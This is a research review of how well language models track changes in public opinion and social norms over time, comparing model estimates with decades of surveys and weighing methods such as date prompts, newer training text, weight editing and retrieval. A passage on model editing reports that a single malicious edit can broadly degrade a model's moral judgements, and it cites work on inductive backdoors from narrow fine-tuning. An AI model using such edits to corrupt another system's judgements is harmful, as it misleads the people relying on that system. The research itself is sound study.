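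## How far behind on norms are current models?

Nobody can yet say how many years models lag behind on norms. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 compared models' answers with decades of opinion surveys. One reports an average lag of 4.5 to 7 years, but much of that figure comes from its definition of a lag. Both studies give better evidence of a related failure, where a model's answer about a country barely changes with the year named in the question.

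### Scoring an answer about opinion

A tester can check a model's answer about who Japan's prime minister is against one name. People disagree about what is acceptable, so the tester has to compare the model's estimate of a norm with the distribution of people's responses. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a survey question from Bangladesh about whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country.

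| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years. A test that accepted only the most common answer would record no change, although the share of people who gave it fell by 31 points.

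Saha and colleagues instead measure how far answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other (the normalised Wasserstein distance, W). They take the gap between the two running totals at each answer, add up the gaps, and divide by the number of steps on the scale. For Bangladesh:

W = (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313) / 3 ≈ 0.25

A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means everybody moved from one end of the scale to the other. The measure takes the order of the answers into account, so someone who switches from "very bad" to "fairly bad" adds a third as much to the distance as someone who switches from "very bad" to "very good". In Bangladesh, the average answer moved by about three quarters of a step on a scale three steps long.

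Scoring by the most common answer can also exaggerate a change. When Americans were asked in 1987 about conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs, the most common answer was "not very strong", at 43.3%. In 1992 it was "strong", at 40.4%, but the distance between the two sets of answers is only 0.024.

Neither case is unusual. Among the question pairs in ChronoCulture whose answer distribution had shifted, 68.2% kept the same most common answer. Among those whose distribution had hardly shifted, 8.5% had a new most common answer. A benchmark with one right answer per date, like those for facts, would miss most of the change in these surveys.

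### The same answer for two dates

Saha and colleagues took their questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which have repeated many questions across countries for decades. The benchmark has 10,360 pairs of one question and one country, each with results from the earliest and latest available surveys. The pairs cover 408 questions, 72 countries and the years 1985 to 2022.

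About a quarter of the pairs are stable, with a distance of at most 0.03, roughly what chance could produce between two samples of 500 people. Over half shifted moderately, by less than 0.10. Another 1,828 shifted strongly, and 390 shifted very strongly, by 0.20 or more, as in Bangladesh.

Six models estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer, once for the older year, once for the newer year and once with no year specified. A bad estimate might only show that a model has little information about a country, so for each model, Saha and colleagues dropped the quarter of question and country combinations on which its undated estimate was furthest from every available survey. This makes the models' results look better.

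| Model | Shifted pairs where both dated estimates are nearest the same survey | Undated estimates nearest the newest survey | Share of the change captured, very strong shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 46% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 47% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 46% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84% | 46% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 48% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 46% | 0.27 |

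For 80% to 87% of the shifted pairs, the estimates for both years were closer to the same survey. Each estimate was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15%. The shared survey was the newer one slightly more often than the older one, so the models don't simply reproduce older norms. Their estimates barely change with the date, and whether they look outdated or current depends on the question.

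The last column shows the median size of the change in a model's estimates, divided by the size of the change in the surveys. It leaves out pairs with identical estimates for both years, which made up 10% to 33% of the very strong shifts. When a model changed its answer after a large shift, the change was usually in the right direction but well under half the size of the change in the surveys. Models also changed their answers when they shouldn't have. In 30% to 36% of the stable pairs, the two estimates differed by more than the surveys did.

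Llama-3.3-70B made every kind of error on a single question about how important religion is in people's lives. Its estimate moved in the right direction but not far enough for the United States, stayed the same for Australia although opinion there had shifted, moved in the wrong direction for India, and moved too far for South Korea.

Ignoring the date can improve accuracy. Saha and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result. A model's undated estimate, used for both years, was accurate for both in 64% to 88% of stable pairs and 48% to 68% of moderate ones, more often than the dated estimates were. This cannot work for the largest shifts, because no single estimate can be within 0.10 of two survey results that are more than 0.20 apart. The dated estimates did a little better on those shifts, with both accurate in 10% to 20% of pairs.

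Newer models seem to have improved more at describing opinion than at tracking changes in it. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the six models when opinion was stable, getting both estimates right in 80% of pairs. For very strong shifts, it got both right in just under 20%, barely more than Qwen3.8-Flash.

### Whether an undated answer is an old one

Most users who ask about public opinion don't name a year, and they probably expect an answer about the present. The undated estimates in Saha and colleagues' test matched the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases. A random choice would also miss the newest survey more often than not, so this result alone doesn't show that models are out of date more than half of the time.

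Saha and colleagues made that comparison for Llama-3.3-70B. Where only two surveys existed, the model was closest to the newest one in 55% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Where there were three or more, it was closest to the newest in 36% of cases, compared with 31% by chance. Weighted by the size of the two groups, the overall rate is 46%, compared with about 41% by chance, so the model leans only slightly towards the newest survey.

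The matching is so close to chance partly because the estimates are imprecise. Llama's undated estimate typically missed even the closest survey by 0.05 to 0.08, depending on how many surveys there were to match, and nearly four fifths of the pairs in the benchmark shifted by less than 0.10. When a model's error is about as large as the change over several decades, the closest survey is a poor guide to the date of the model's information.

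The wording of the request matters about as much. For 300 pairs, Saha and colleagues replaced the original instruction with one asking Llama to estimate either the results of a nationally representative survey or the answers of 100 adults. This moved its estimates by 0.06 to 0.07 on average. The main patterns stayed the same, but rephrasing a question may change the model's estimate more than the country's opinion has changed in twenty years.

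Naming the year in the prompt helped little overall. Depending on the model and the year named, it improved 20% to 44% of the estimates and made a similar share worse. In pairs with a very strong shift, naming the older year improved all six models by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, but naming the newer year hardly helped, probably because so little of the text about opinion has a usable date.

Models had the most trouble with politics and economics. On democracy, their estimates were accurate for both years in 71% of pairs when opinion was stable, but in only 17% after large shifts. On family matters, the figure after large shifts was 40%. Accuracy after large shifts also varied by region. On the World Values Survey questions, models were accurate for both years in 71% of Western pairs and 72% of pairs from the Middle East and North Africa when opinion was stable. After large shifts, the figures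 were 35% and 16%. A developer who checks a model against one recent survey would miss these drops in accuracy.

### Forty countries on a map

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tried to measure the lag in years. They used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten World Values Survey questions to two scores for each country. The first score runs from traditional to secular values and is based on questions about God, national pride, authority, abortion and what children should learn. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and is based on questions about trust, happiness, petitions, homosexuality and national priorities. Together, the scores give a country's position on the map, and repeated surveys show how that position changes.

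Four models estimated the survey's answers for 40 countries where it had been run at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. When a prompt named only the country, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. By this measure, models describe countries' broad values fairly well, and better than they describe differences in everyday manners.

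Daryani and colleagues estimated the lag for the 36 countries that had moved noticeably. They found the survey closest to each of these undated answers and counted the years between it and the country's latest survey.

| Model | Mean lag in years | Median lag in years | Countries nearest the latest survey | Share of change captured, ten countries with a clear direction | Reversals reproduced, of six |
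|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 0 | 56% | 0.56 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 0 | 58% | 0.68 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 42% | 0.58 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 36% | 0.45 | 1 |

The mean lags don't directly measure how far behind models are, because the method can't give a negative lag. If a model's answer is off in any direction and is nearest an older survey, it counts as years behind, but no answer can count as years ahead. For Gemini and Qwen the median lag is zero, so a minority of countries produces the whole average. The mean lags also agree suspiciously well with the simple averaging model, in which text with a mean age of six years produces answers six years old.

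The method would show a lag even if surveys were picked at random. Of the 36 countries, 22 had three surveys and 14 had four, so picking one survey per country at random would hit the latest 30% of the time and lag by about 1.2 surveys on average. The models lagged by 0.67 surveys (Gemini), 0.69 (Qwen), 0.89 (GPT-5.5) and 0.97 (Claude). Claude's margin of error runs from 0.69 to 1.25, so its result is not clearly better than random picking.

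Average distances are more informative because they take into account how close each answer was to every survey, not only the nearest one. By that measure, every model fitted the latest survey best, and the fit got worse as the surveys got older. Gemini's answers were on average 0.155 units from the latest surveys and 0.186 from the ones before. Claude's were 0.180 and 0.184 units away, so the two were almost equally close. This suggests that Gemini's picture of norms is close to the latest survey and Claude's is somewhere between the last two. The surveys were usually five to eight years apart.

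Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found signs of fairly current answers in *On the alignment of large language models with global human opinion*. According to Daryani and colleagues, the study compared models' answers with three successive rounds of the World Values Survey and found that, for the five countries the models already matched well, agreement was highest with the most recent round. This is little evidence about countries that models match badly, where it would be harder to tell outdated knowledge from a lack of knowledge.

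A model with a lag of zero can still be out of date, because most of the latest surveys date from 2017 to 2020. A model released in 2026 has a lag of zero for Brazil if its answers best match the 2018 survey. Those answers could be eight years out of date, or they could be right about 2026 and match 2018 best only because no later survey exists.

### Change, timing and reversals

The evidence that models understate change doesn't depend on how a lag is defined. Daryani and colleagues named the year of each survey in the prompt and compared each country's path in a model's answers with its path in the surveys. In the ten countries that moved in a clear direction, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the movement. Across all 36 countries the shortfall was smaller, and for Gemini and Qwen it was too small to rule out chance. For the four countries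 that had hardly changed, such as Colombia and Russia, every model's answers moved further than the survey results did.

Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values over the period, so a model could get the general direction right by moving every country that way, without information about any particular country. Daryani and colleagues checked for this by comparing each step in a model's path with the country's real step over the same years, then shuffling the model's steps and comparing again. If the model had the timing right, shuffling should make the match worse.

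It did so reliably only for Gemini. Claude's result was borderline, and GPT-5.5 passed only when the analysis was limited to the 14 countries with four surveys. Qwen never passed, although its answers about countries changed the most from year to year. A developer who looked only at the size of those changes would think Qwen was the best of the four at following change.

Reversals are a harder test because following the general trend gives the wrong answer. Six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) reversed direction, giving 24 cases across four models. To count a reversal as reproduced, Daryani and colleagues required a sharp turn at the right survey and at least half of the real distance travelled around it. The models made the turn in seven cases, and in four of those they also covered enough distance. For Zimbabwe in 2012, Claude reversed direction almost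 exactly, as the surveys did, but covered only 19% of the distance.

Models' failure to follow reversals is a particular problem for developers who hope to correct old figures by extending a trend. The liberalising trend in American opinion on same-sex relations has reversed since 2021, but in a self-published test, GPT-4o predicted that the 2024 General Social Survey, which came after its training, would show further liberalisation. This was a failed forecast, not a failure to recall the past, and many human forecasters would probably have made the same mistake. But a model implicitly makes the same kind of forecast when it answers questions about "today" from text that ends a year or two earlier.

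### Twenty years of manners

The map covers broad values. Eriksson and colleagues, who ran the survey of 90 societies, made a similar comparison for everyday manners, using the 26 societies and 120 scenarios that their survey shares with the older one by Gelfand and colleagues. They asked four models how appropriate people would find each scenario now and how appropriate people would have found it twenty years earlier, then compared the difference with the measured change between 2000–2003 and 2023–2024.

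| Model | Correlation with measured change, all scenarios | Correlation without headphones | Direction of change correct, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.35 | 65% |

Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have given the right direction 56% of the time, and only Gemini did better. The correlations for GPT-5 and Claude disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues left out the ten scenarios about listening to headphones. Headphones are a special case because the spread of portable music players and phones gave people an obvious reason to write about the change. No similar development gave them a reason to write about crying in public, although its rating rose even more.

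Eriksson and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory. It is a severe test because manners hardly changed in those twenty years, so a good part of the measured change comes from errors in the two surveys, which no model could have predicted. Gemini also had the advantage of some step-by-step reasoning before each answer, which the researchers couldn't switch off, while GPT-5.4 and Claude ran without it. Still, another Gemini model had the best timing on the cultural map, so this one's lead may not be due to chance.

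If a model can't identify which manners have loosened since 2003, its answers about them don't reflect any particular year, so it isn't useful to call them out of date. This matters little to users while the norms are stable, but it would matter a great deal for a norm that changed as fast as opinion on same-sex marriage did.

### When models are ahead of the surveys

Daryani and colleagues found that when a prompt named only the country, three of the four models placed countries further towards self-expression values than the latest surveys did, by 0.04 units for Claude, 0.09 for GPT-5.5 and 0.12 for Qwen. Gemini showed no such error. A model that lagged behind would err in the opposite direction, placing most countries too close to survival values, because most countries have moved away from those values.

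Changes in the countries since their last survey, which the models could have learned about from newer text, don't explain the excess well. It stayed almost as large when the prompt named the exact year of the survey, though naming a year has little effect on any of these answers. Claude and GPT-5.5 also erred the other way on the second axis, placing countries slightly too close to traditional values. Up-to-date information would more likely have moved both scores forward.

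Qwen placed countries too far forward on both axes, yet the nearest-survey method gave it a lag of 4.7 years. Both results can be true, since Qwen may be ahead on some countries and behind on others. But a developer who read only the lag would look for newer training text, which could push Qwen's average further from the surveys.

Age may explain part of the lean towards self-expression. When Galarnyk and colleagues compared 11 models with American annotators, nine were closest to people aged 18 to 29. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one small American sample. If a country's opinions are changing because younger generations are replacing older ones, a model that resembles the young will seem ahead of its time, but only because it overrepresents one part of the present population. If young people's views change direction, as they may have on abortion in the United States, the model's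 apparent lead could become an error in the other direction.

Errors about manners don't seem to come mainly from outdated norms either. Eriksson and colleagues found that all four of their models rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale five points long. Norms have become slightly more permissive, so outdated norms could explain some of this strictness. But even the rating for crying, which changed most, rose by little more than half a point in two decades, so an average error of 0.64 must come mainly from something else.

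Lag, bias and lack of information need different fixes. Training on newer text might fix lag, but it won't fix a bias towards one age group's opinions, and it may not help with a country that people write little about. A single score for a model's distance from the latest survey combines all three problems.

### What the surveys can't show

The newest survey results in *ChronoCulture* are from 2022, and the newest on the cultural map are from India in 2023. Saha and colleagues note that the next round of the World Values Survey, Wave 8, had not come out when they wrote. These tests therefore can't measure how a training cutoff affects the way a model describes public opinion. Claude Opus 4.8 has training data up to January 2026. Its developer could have collected the published survey results for 2018 and years of commentary on them, so if the model still describes an earlier Japan, its cutoff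 isn't the reason.

Changes in norms after a model's training cutoff would add to any error these studies found. Yearly polls such as Gallup's extend to 2026, but they cover one country and a short list of questions.

A poor estimate also doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may have learned how a society changed and still fail to use that knowledge when a prompt only names a year. The distinction may matter to people who study opinion, but a user who asks a plain question gets an answer that misses the change in either case.

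Many of the survey questions aren't about social norms in Cristina Bicchieri's sense. The ten questions used to make the cultural map include happiness and trust in strangers, but none is about what people believe others expect. The everyday scenarios come closer because they are about what is appropriate. If people's beliefs about each other change faster than their private opinions, as they did among the men in Riyadh, a model could be further behind on norms than any of these comparisons show.

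All of the tests concern reported norms. The model has to estimate how a population would answer, usually as a list of percentages, which few people request from an assistant. None of the tests measures the standard a model applies when it edits a message or advises someone about a wedding. Daryani and colleagues' four models placed Thailand least accurately, but a model with poor figures for Thailand might still give a Thai user suitable advice, for instance because the user's messages show what is normal there. A model could also report the latest Thai survey exactly and still write by a standard it learned from American text of the 2010s.

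## What happens when methods built for facts are applied to norms?

A developer who wants to update a model's norms will probably start with the methods that work for facts such as who is prime minister. These include stating the date, training on newer text, editing the weights and searching the web. Each method relies on an assumption that is true of office-holders but often false of norms. The evidence of failure is strongest for editing, which has clearly failed in experiments on moral judgements. Training on newer text has brought little benefit on related tasks, though the models tested were mostly old. The case against stating the date or searching the web still rests mainly on reasoning rather than experiments.

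### Stating the date

Some models, including Meta's Llama 3, receive the current date in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. To update a norm, the date would have to affect everything the model writes, including its tone and unstated assumptions.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that a stated date can have a much narrower effect than that. They tested which year a model treats as current both by asking it for the year, in ten different wordings, and by having it continue phrases such as "In 2015 there". For the phrases, they checked whether the model preferred a past-tense verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). They took the first year for which it no longer preferred the past tense as the current year implied by its grammar.

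Researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to expect an instruction stating the current year. They then told it that the year was 1900, 1901, and so on up to 2250. The model named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time and always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. When told that the year was 1988, the model said it was 1988 but still used the past tense for 2015.

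Those two percentages come from one small model. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with mixed results. Qwen3.5-27B always named the stated year and used the matching tense 53.3% of the time, the best result for tense. Qwen3.5-9B also named the year every time but used the matching tense only 1.1% of the time.

Changing the weights of OLMo 2 didn't make the two measures agree either. Fine-tuning on examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount changed the year the model named, but its tense matched the target year in only one of eight attempts. Direct editing could bring the tense to within six years of the target, but the model still gave the year as 2022 or 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that models learn the link between years and tense during pretraining, and learn to name a current year only in post-training.

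This study tests a model's sense of the date, so applying it to norms relies on an analogy with verb tense. If a model learned how blunt an email should be the way it learned tense, from how people wrote, a date in the prompt may change the year the model names without changing how blunt it makes the email. The closest direct evidence comes from Saha and colleagues, who studied reported norms and found that naming a year improved about as many estimates as it worsened. Applied norms would be easy to test, for instance by giving a model the same email to edit under several stated dates.

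Researchers have also tried prompting models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports both potential and limitations for this approach. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results with prompts based on recall. The largest gains came on counterfactual questions, where the relevant knowledge has only a causal connection to the question. This suggests that simpler prompts work least well when the connection is indirect, so they may also work poorly for norms, such as the right tone for an email, whose connection to a date is very indirect.

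### Training on newer text

Continual pretraining trains a model to predict newer text, on the assumption that it will learn what has changed. That assumption is reasonable for a new prime minister, whose name appears in thousands of articles. Early experiments suggested that the method works less well when a task depends on how a community sees things.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, collected a million comments a month from two Reddit news forums, from March 2017 to February 2020. They trained 36 versions of BERT, an early Google language model, each on a single month. These versions were about 1% better at predicting missing words in political comments from their own month than a version trained on a mixture of all the months. They then trained the models to identify which of five political forums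 a comment came from. Matching the month made no clear difference on this task, where the monthly versions averaged 43.81 out of 100 and the mixed version averaged 43.84.

Names explain much of this result. They made up less than 5% of the test words but accounted for over a third of the improvement in word prediction. The biggest gains came on names in the news, such as Kavanaugh in October 2018, when the US Senate confirmed him to the Supreme Court. All five forums were discussing Kavanaugh, so recognising his name didn't help the models tell the forums apart. The forums differed in their attitudes to such people. When Donald Trump fired his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, a user of one forum expressed sympathy for Tillerson and a user of another insulted him. The news forums ban openly partisan posts, so newer text from the political forums might have taught the models more.

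Newer labelled examples did help. Models trained for the task on political comments from the same month, each labelled with its forum, scored about 5% higher than models trained on a mix of months. This suggests that developers need recent judgements as well as recent text to keep models current on norms, and would have to decide whose judgements to collect.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?*, tested twelve versions of a model whose developers had updated it with new tweets every three months, up to September 2022. Across seven classification tasks, the last version scored about one point lower than the first. The score for hate-speech detection fell the most, from 50.6 to 45.9.

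However, all the test tweets in those seven tasks were older than the first update, so the results give little evidence of how the updates affected performance on new posts. If the later versions had learned a newer sense of what is hateful, applying it would have been scored as an error under the old labels. Attanasio and colleagues therefore added a test on 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election. The version updated with tweets from the last quarter of 2020 did worst at detecting hateful or offensive tweets. The researchers suggest that tweets from just after the election may have hurt its performance.

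Both studies are dated, because their models were tiny by current standards and worked as classifiers, not assistants. More recently, *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on labelling Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. Each model was scored with F1, which for hateful posts combines the share that the model catches with the share of its "hateful" labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1. On posts from later years, most models were worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising acceptable ones. GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts, although its training text ran to October 2023, covering the whole period.

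Much of that fall probably comes from a drop in the share of posts that were hateful. One small model in the study never correctly identified a hateful post, which suggests that it labelled nearly everything acceptable. If so, its scores imply that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 but only about 29% in 2022. When hateful posts become rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags as hateful will be acceptable, so its score on hateful posts falls even if its error rates stay the same. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, this effect alone would have lowered its score on hateful posts to about 0.63. Its score on acceptable posts would have risen from 0.74 to about 0.78, but it stayed at 0.74. GPT-4o therefore seems to have done slightly worse on the later posts, by a few points rather than 16.

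In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word of the same meaning. This changed GPT-4o's verdict on 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models had changed verdicts on more than 10%. The new words dated from 2020 to 2023, so many of them were probably in GPT-4o's training data.

Neither experiment isolates a change in norms. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of "gammon", which means ham but has become a political insult in Britain. A model that misses the insult may be applying a current standard of what is offensive to an outdated meaning of the word. They say that changes in meaning, topic and attitude are notoriously hard to separate, and they don't try to. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a lexicon of hateful language covering more than a century, reports that earlier studies consistently found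 sharp drops in performance when classifiers were applied to text from a distant date. Those drops could have the same mixture of causes.

Some evidence suggests that models retain information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, with made-up names in place of the real ones. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy. After further training on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%. In principle, a developer could use such a signal to favour whatever a model learned last. But a model can learn an outdated norm late in training, for example from an old etiquette column, and the study tested only facts about individuals.

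These studies show that newer text can improve word prediction without improving a socially sensitive judgement. The same is plausible for norms in current models, but none of the experiments tested it.

### Editing a moral judgement

To edit a fact with ROME, a developer needs a subject, such as Japan, and a new answer, such as the name of its prime minister. Suppose the developer instead wants to raise a model's tipping norm from 15% to 20%. The norm affects how the model plans a weekend budget, advises someone who left 12%, and describes a waiter's reaction to a few coins in a short story. These tasks have no common subject, and only some of them call for a percentage. Changing a fact also affects other answers, as when Japan got its first female prime minister, but a developer could list most of them.

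In one set of experiments, edits to moral judgements did not spread far enough. Ripa and Davies (2026) used GPT-4 to write over 1,200 edits for *CounterMoral*. Each edit replaces a model's usual judgement of an action with an unusual one, to make the test hard. For example, the edited model should say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They mainly tested GPT-2 XL, and the scores give the share of cases in which it produced the new judgement.

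| Method | Original wording | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| IKE, which puts examples in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| SERAC, which sends relevant requests to a second model | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

ROME edits nearly always produced the new judgement when the wording stayed the same, but only about a quarter of the time when a prompt described the action differently. Ripa and Davies attribute this to the way ROME ties an edit to its subject, which here was the phrase describing the action. "Bending the rules during an exam" is a different phrase from "cheating on an exam", so the edited layer receives a different key and the correction may not apply. People can describe cheating in far more ways than they can name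 a country.

LoRA did much better, so a developer could avoid the worst of this problem by using it. Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's success may mean a model stores moral judgements more diffusely than facts. Their experiment gives little support for that idea, since they didn't run the same comparison on facts.

An edit can also affect things it shouldn't. Ripa and Davies found almost no effect on neighbouring judgements, but they describe their test as limited. For each edit, they measured how the probabilities of particular words changed in ten similar prompts, which can easily miss a change in longer answers.

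*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) shows how much a short-answer test can miss. After ROME edits to facts such as the capital of Albania, the model's answers to yes-or-no questions hardly changed, but its longer answers often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. The longer answers were also more likely to justify harm or deception. A developer who updates a list of capitals could therefore disturb a model's norms without noticing.

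*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) edits moral behaviour directly by fitting it into the format used for facts. In one version, the subject is a whole scenario and the object is the model's action. In a second, the subject is an action and the object is the moral judgement of it. The paper counts an edit as successful only if the model's answers to everything else stay the same.

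Huang and colleagues then applied single edits and measured the model's moral accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly, across other scenarios. One edit could raise accuracy broadly if it was benevolent or lower it broadly if it was malicious. Methods that changed the model's weights generally had a larger effect than instructions in the prompt. They present this as both a way to steer a model and a danger. For a developer who wants to update one norm, it is a failure of locality, because a model edited to accept one practice could become more lenient about others.

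Some spread is desirable, since a changed norm should affect related cases. If a community comes to accept arriving late to parties, it may or may not accept arriving late to dinners, and it probably won't accept it at funerals. Someone editing the model would need to know which cases the change covers, and often the community hasn't settled that.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow subject can have even wider effects. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model on outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A likely explanation is that old bird names appear in old books alongside the opinions and manners of the time, so training on the names made the model more likely to reproduce the rest of the period too. If so, a model's vocabulary, facts and norms are connected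 through the dates of the texts they appear in.

That connection could be useful. *Set the Clock* relied on a similar one: it fine-tuned a model on one year's answers, and the model then preferred that year on new questions. Perhaps fine-tuning on a few thousand current facts would also make a model's social norms more current. The results for verb tense make this doubtful as a general method. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a model on shifted years, the year implied by its verb tense came within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, but stayed near 2020 for 1988, 2005 and 2223. A model might therefore take on only some habits of the target year, and a developer would have to test each one.

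Editing is thus the only method that experiments have shown to fail on moral content, both when an edit spreads too little and when it spreads too far. But these experiments replaced usual judgements with strange ones, or good behaviour with bad, and none replaced an outdated norm with its successor. Huang and colleagues also score accuracy on deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, which assumes a correct answer where people may well disagree. If a community splits 60 to 40 on a norm, there is no single answer for an editor to write into the weights.

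### Searching for an unwritten rule

Retrieval depends on some page having the right answer and the model recognising it. If two pages disagree about the minimum wage for restaurant servers, the model can rely on the labour department's page, because the department publishes the rule that employers must follow. Nobody has that authority over an unwritten norm, which consists of what people expect of each other. A page about tipping gives one writer's impression of those expectations, or tries to change them, so neither the Emily Post Institute's 15% to 20% nor Qantas's 20% to 25% has authority over the other. The newest page isn't necessarily the best either, because a column from 2026 doesn't replace one from 2024 the way a new prime minister replaces the last. Combining many pages would show what advisers recommend, which for tipping is often more than people say they leave. This is an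 argument, not an experimental result, and testing it would require an agreed answer to score the model against.

### Norms that work like facts

Some information about norms does meet the conditions that factual methods need. Codified rules, such as laws, official spellings and an organisation's style guide, are the clearest case, because each new version replaces the old one. A model can search for the current version just as it would search for the name of the current office-holder. But the search finds only the rule, which people may ignore or disapprove of.

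Methods built for facts also work well for survey results, if the population, question and date stay attached to the figure. In the survey data that Saha and colleagues used, 46.5% of people in France agreed in 2010 that people worry too much about the environment's future and too little about jobs and prices today, compared with 17.4% in 2020. The second figure doesn't make the first false. A developer could add both to the training text with their dates, or let the model look them up. Saha and colleagues go further and suggest training models to predict how answers change between surveys.

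Ishiba's term as prime minister ended on a known day, but a survey result has no end date and becomes less reliable over time. Daryani and colleagues list World Values Survey interviews in Chile in 2000, 2006, 2012 and 2018. A model that retrieved the 2018 result in 2026 would be giving an eight-year-old figure, though its answer could include the figure's age.

The table applies the same reasoning to other kinds of content. It is a judgement based on how the methods work, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

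| Content | What factual methods can keep current | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and official spellings | The text in force and its date | Whether people follow or approve of it |
| Style guides | The term recommended in each edition | Whether the people described prefer that term |
| Survey results | The response distribution for a population and date | Changes since the survey, and questions nobody asked |
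| Published etiquette advice | What a named adviser recommended in a given year | What people actually expect |
| Unwritten manners and tone | Very little | The norm itself |

One request can involve several of these rows. For a weekend budget in Chicago, a model with web search could find the legal minimum wage for servers, the average tip Toast recorded in the latest quarter, and the tip range the Emily Post Institute recommends. Each would be correct, with a source and usually a date. The model would still have to choose one percentage for the budget, with no guidance from the three sources on which to use.

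## Why does newer text not replace the norms learned in post-training?

A model drawing up a weekend budget for Chicago has to choose a figure for tips, however much recent text it has read. Post-training probably has a large influence on that figure. The example answers, ratings and written principles used in post-training reflect what their makers found acceptable at the time, and each kind of material has its own date. A model with a training cutoff in January 2026 may have learned how to answer from examples written in 2023 and ratings collected in 2022.

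### Example answers set the stance early

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked when four small open models changed their stances on contested subjects during post-training. Two models came from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 subjects, including whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

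The first step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared two public collections of examples, WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains model-generated instructions and answers. Of the examples about the 11 subjects, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The models soon resembled whichever collection they had learned from. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. After training on Alpaca, its share of neutral answers rose by only one point and its share of supportive answers by 15.

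The second step was preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers that people or AI systems have ranked. Stances changed much less with two widely used collections of rankings. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them. Most of the shifts they list for one collection are 10 points or less, but support for action on climate change rose by 27 points under one algorithm.

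The rankings had little effect because the two answers in a pair usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which the answers took opposite stances. Training on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation) raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points, but another algorithm, PPO, barely changed its stance. Rankings can change a stance if the answers contrast clearly and the algorithm lets the model change enough.

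For everyday manners, the tone of an answer may itself be the norm. A model could still learn how blunt an email should be from old rankings that hardly affect its stance on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues didn't measure this.

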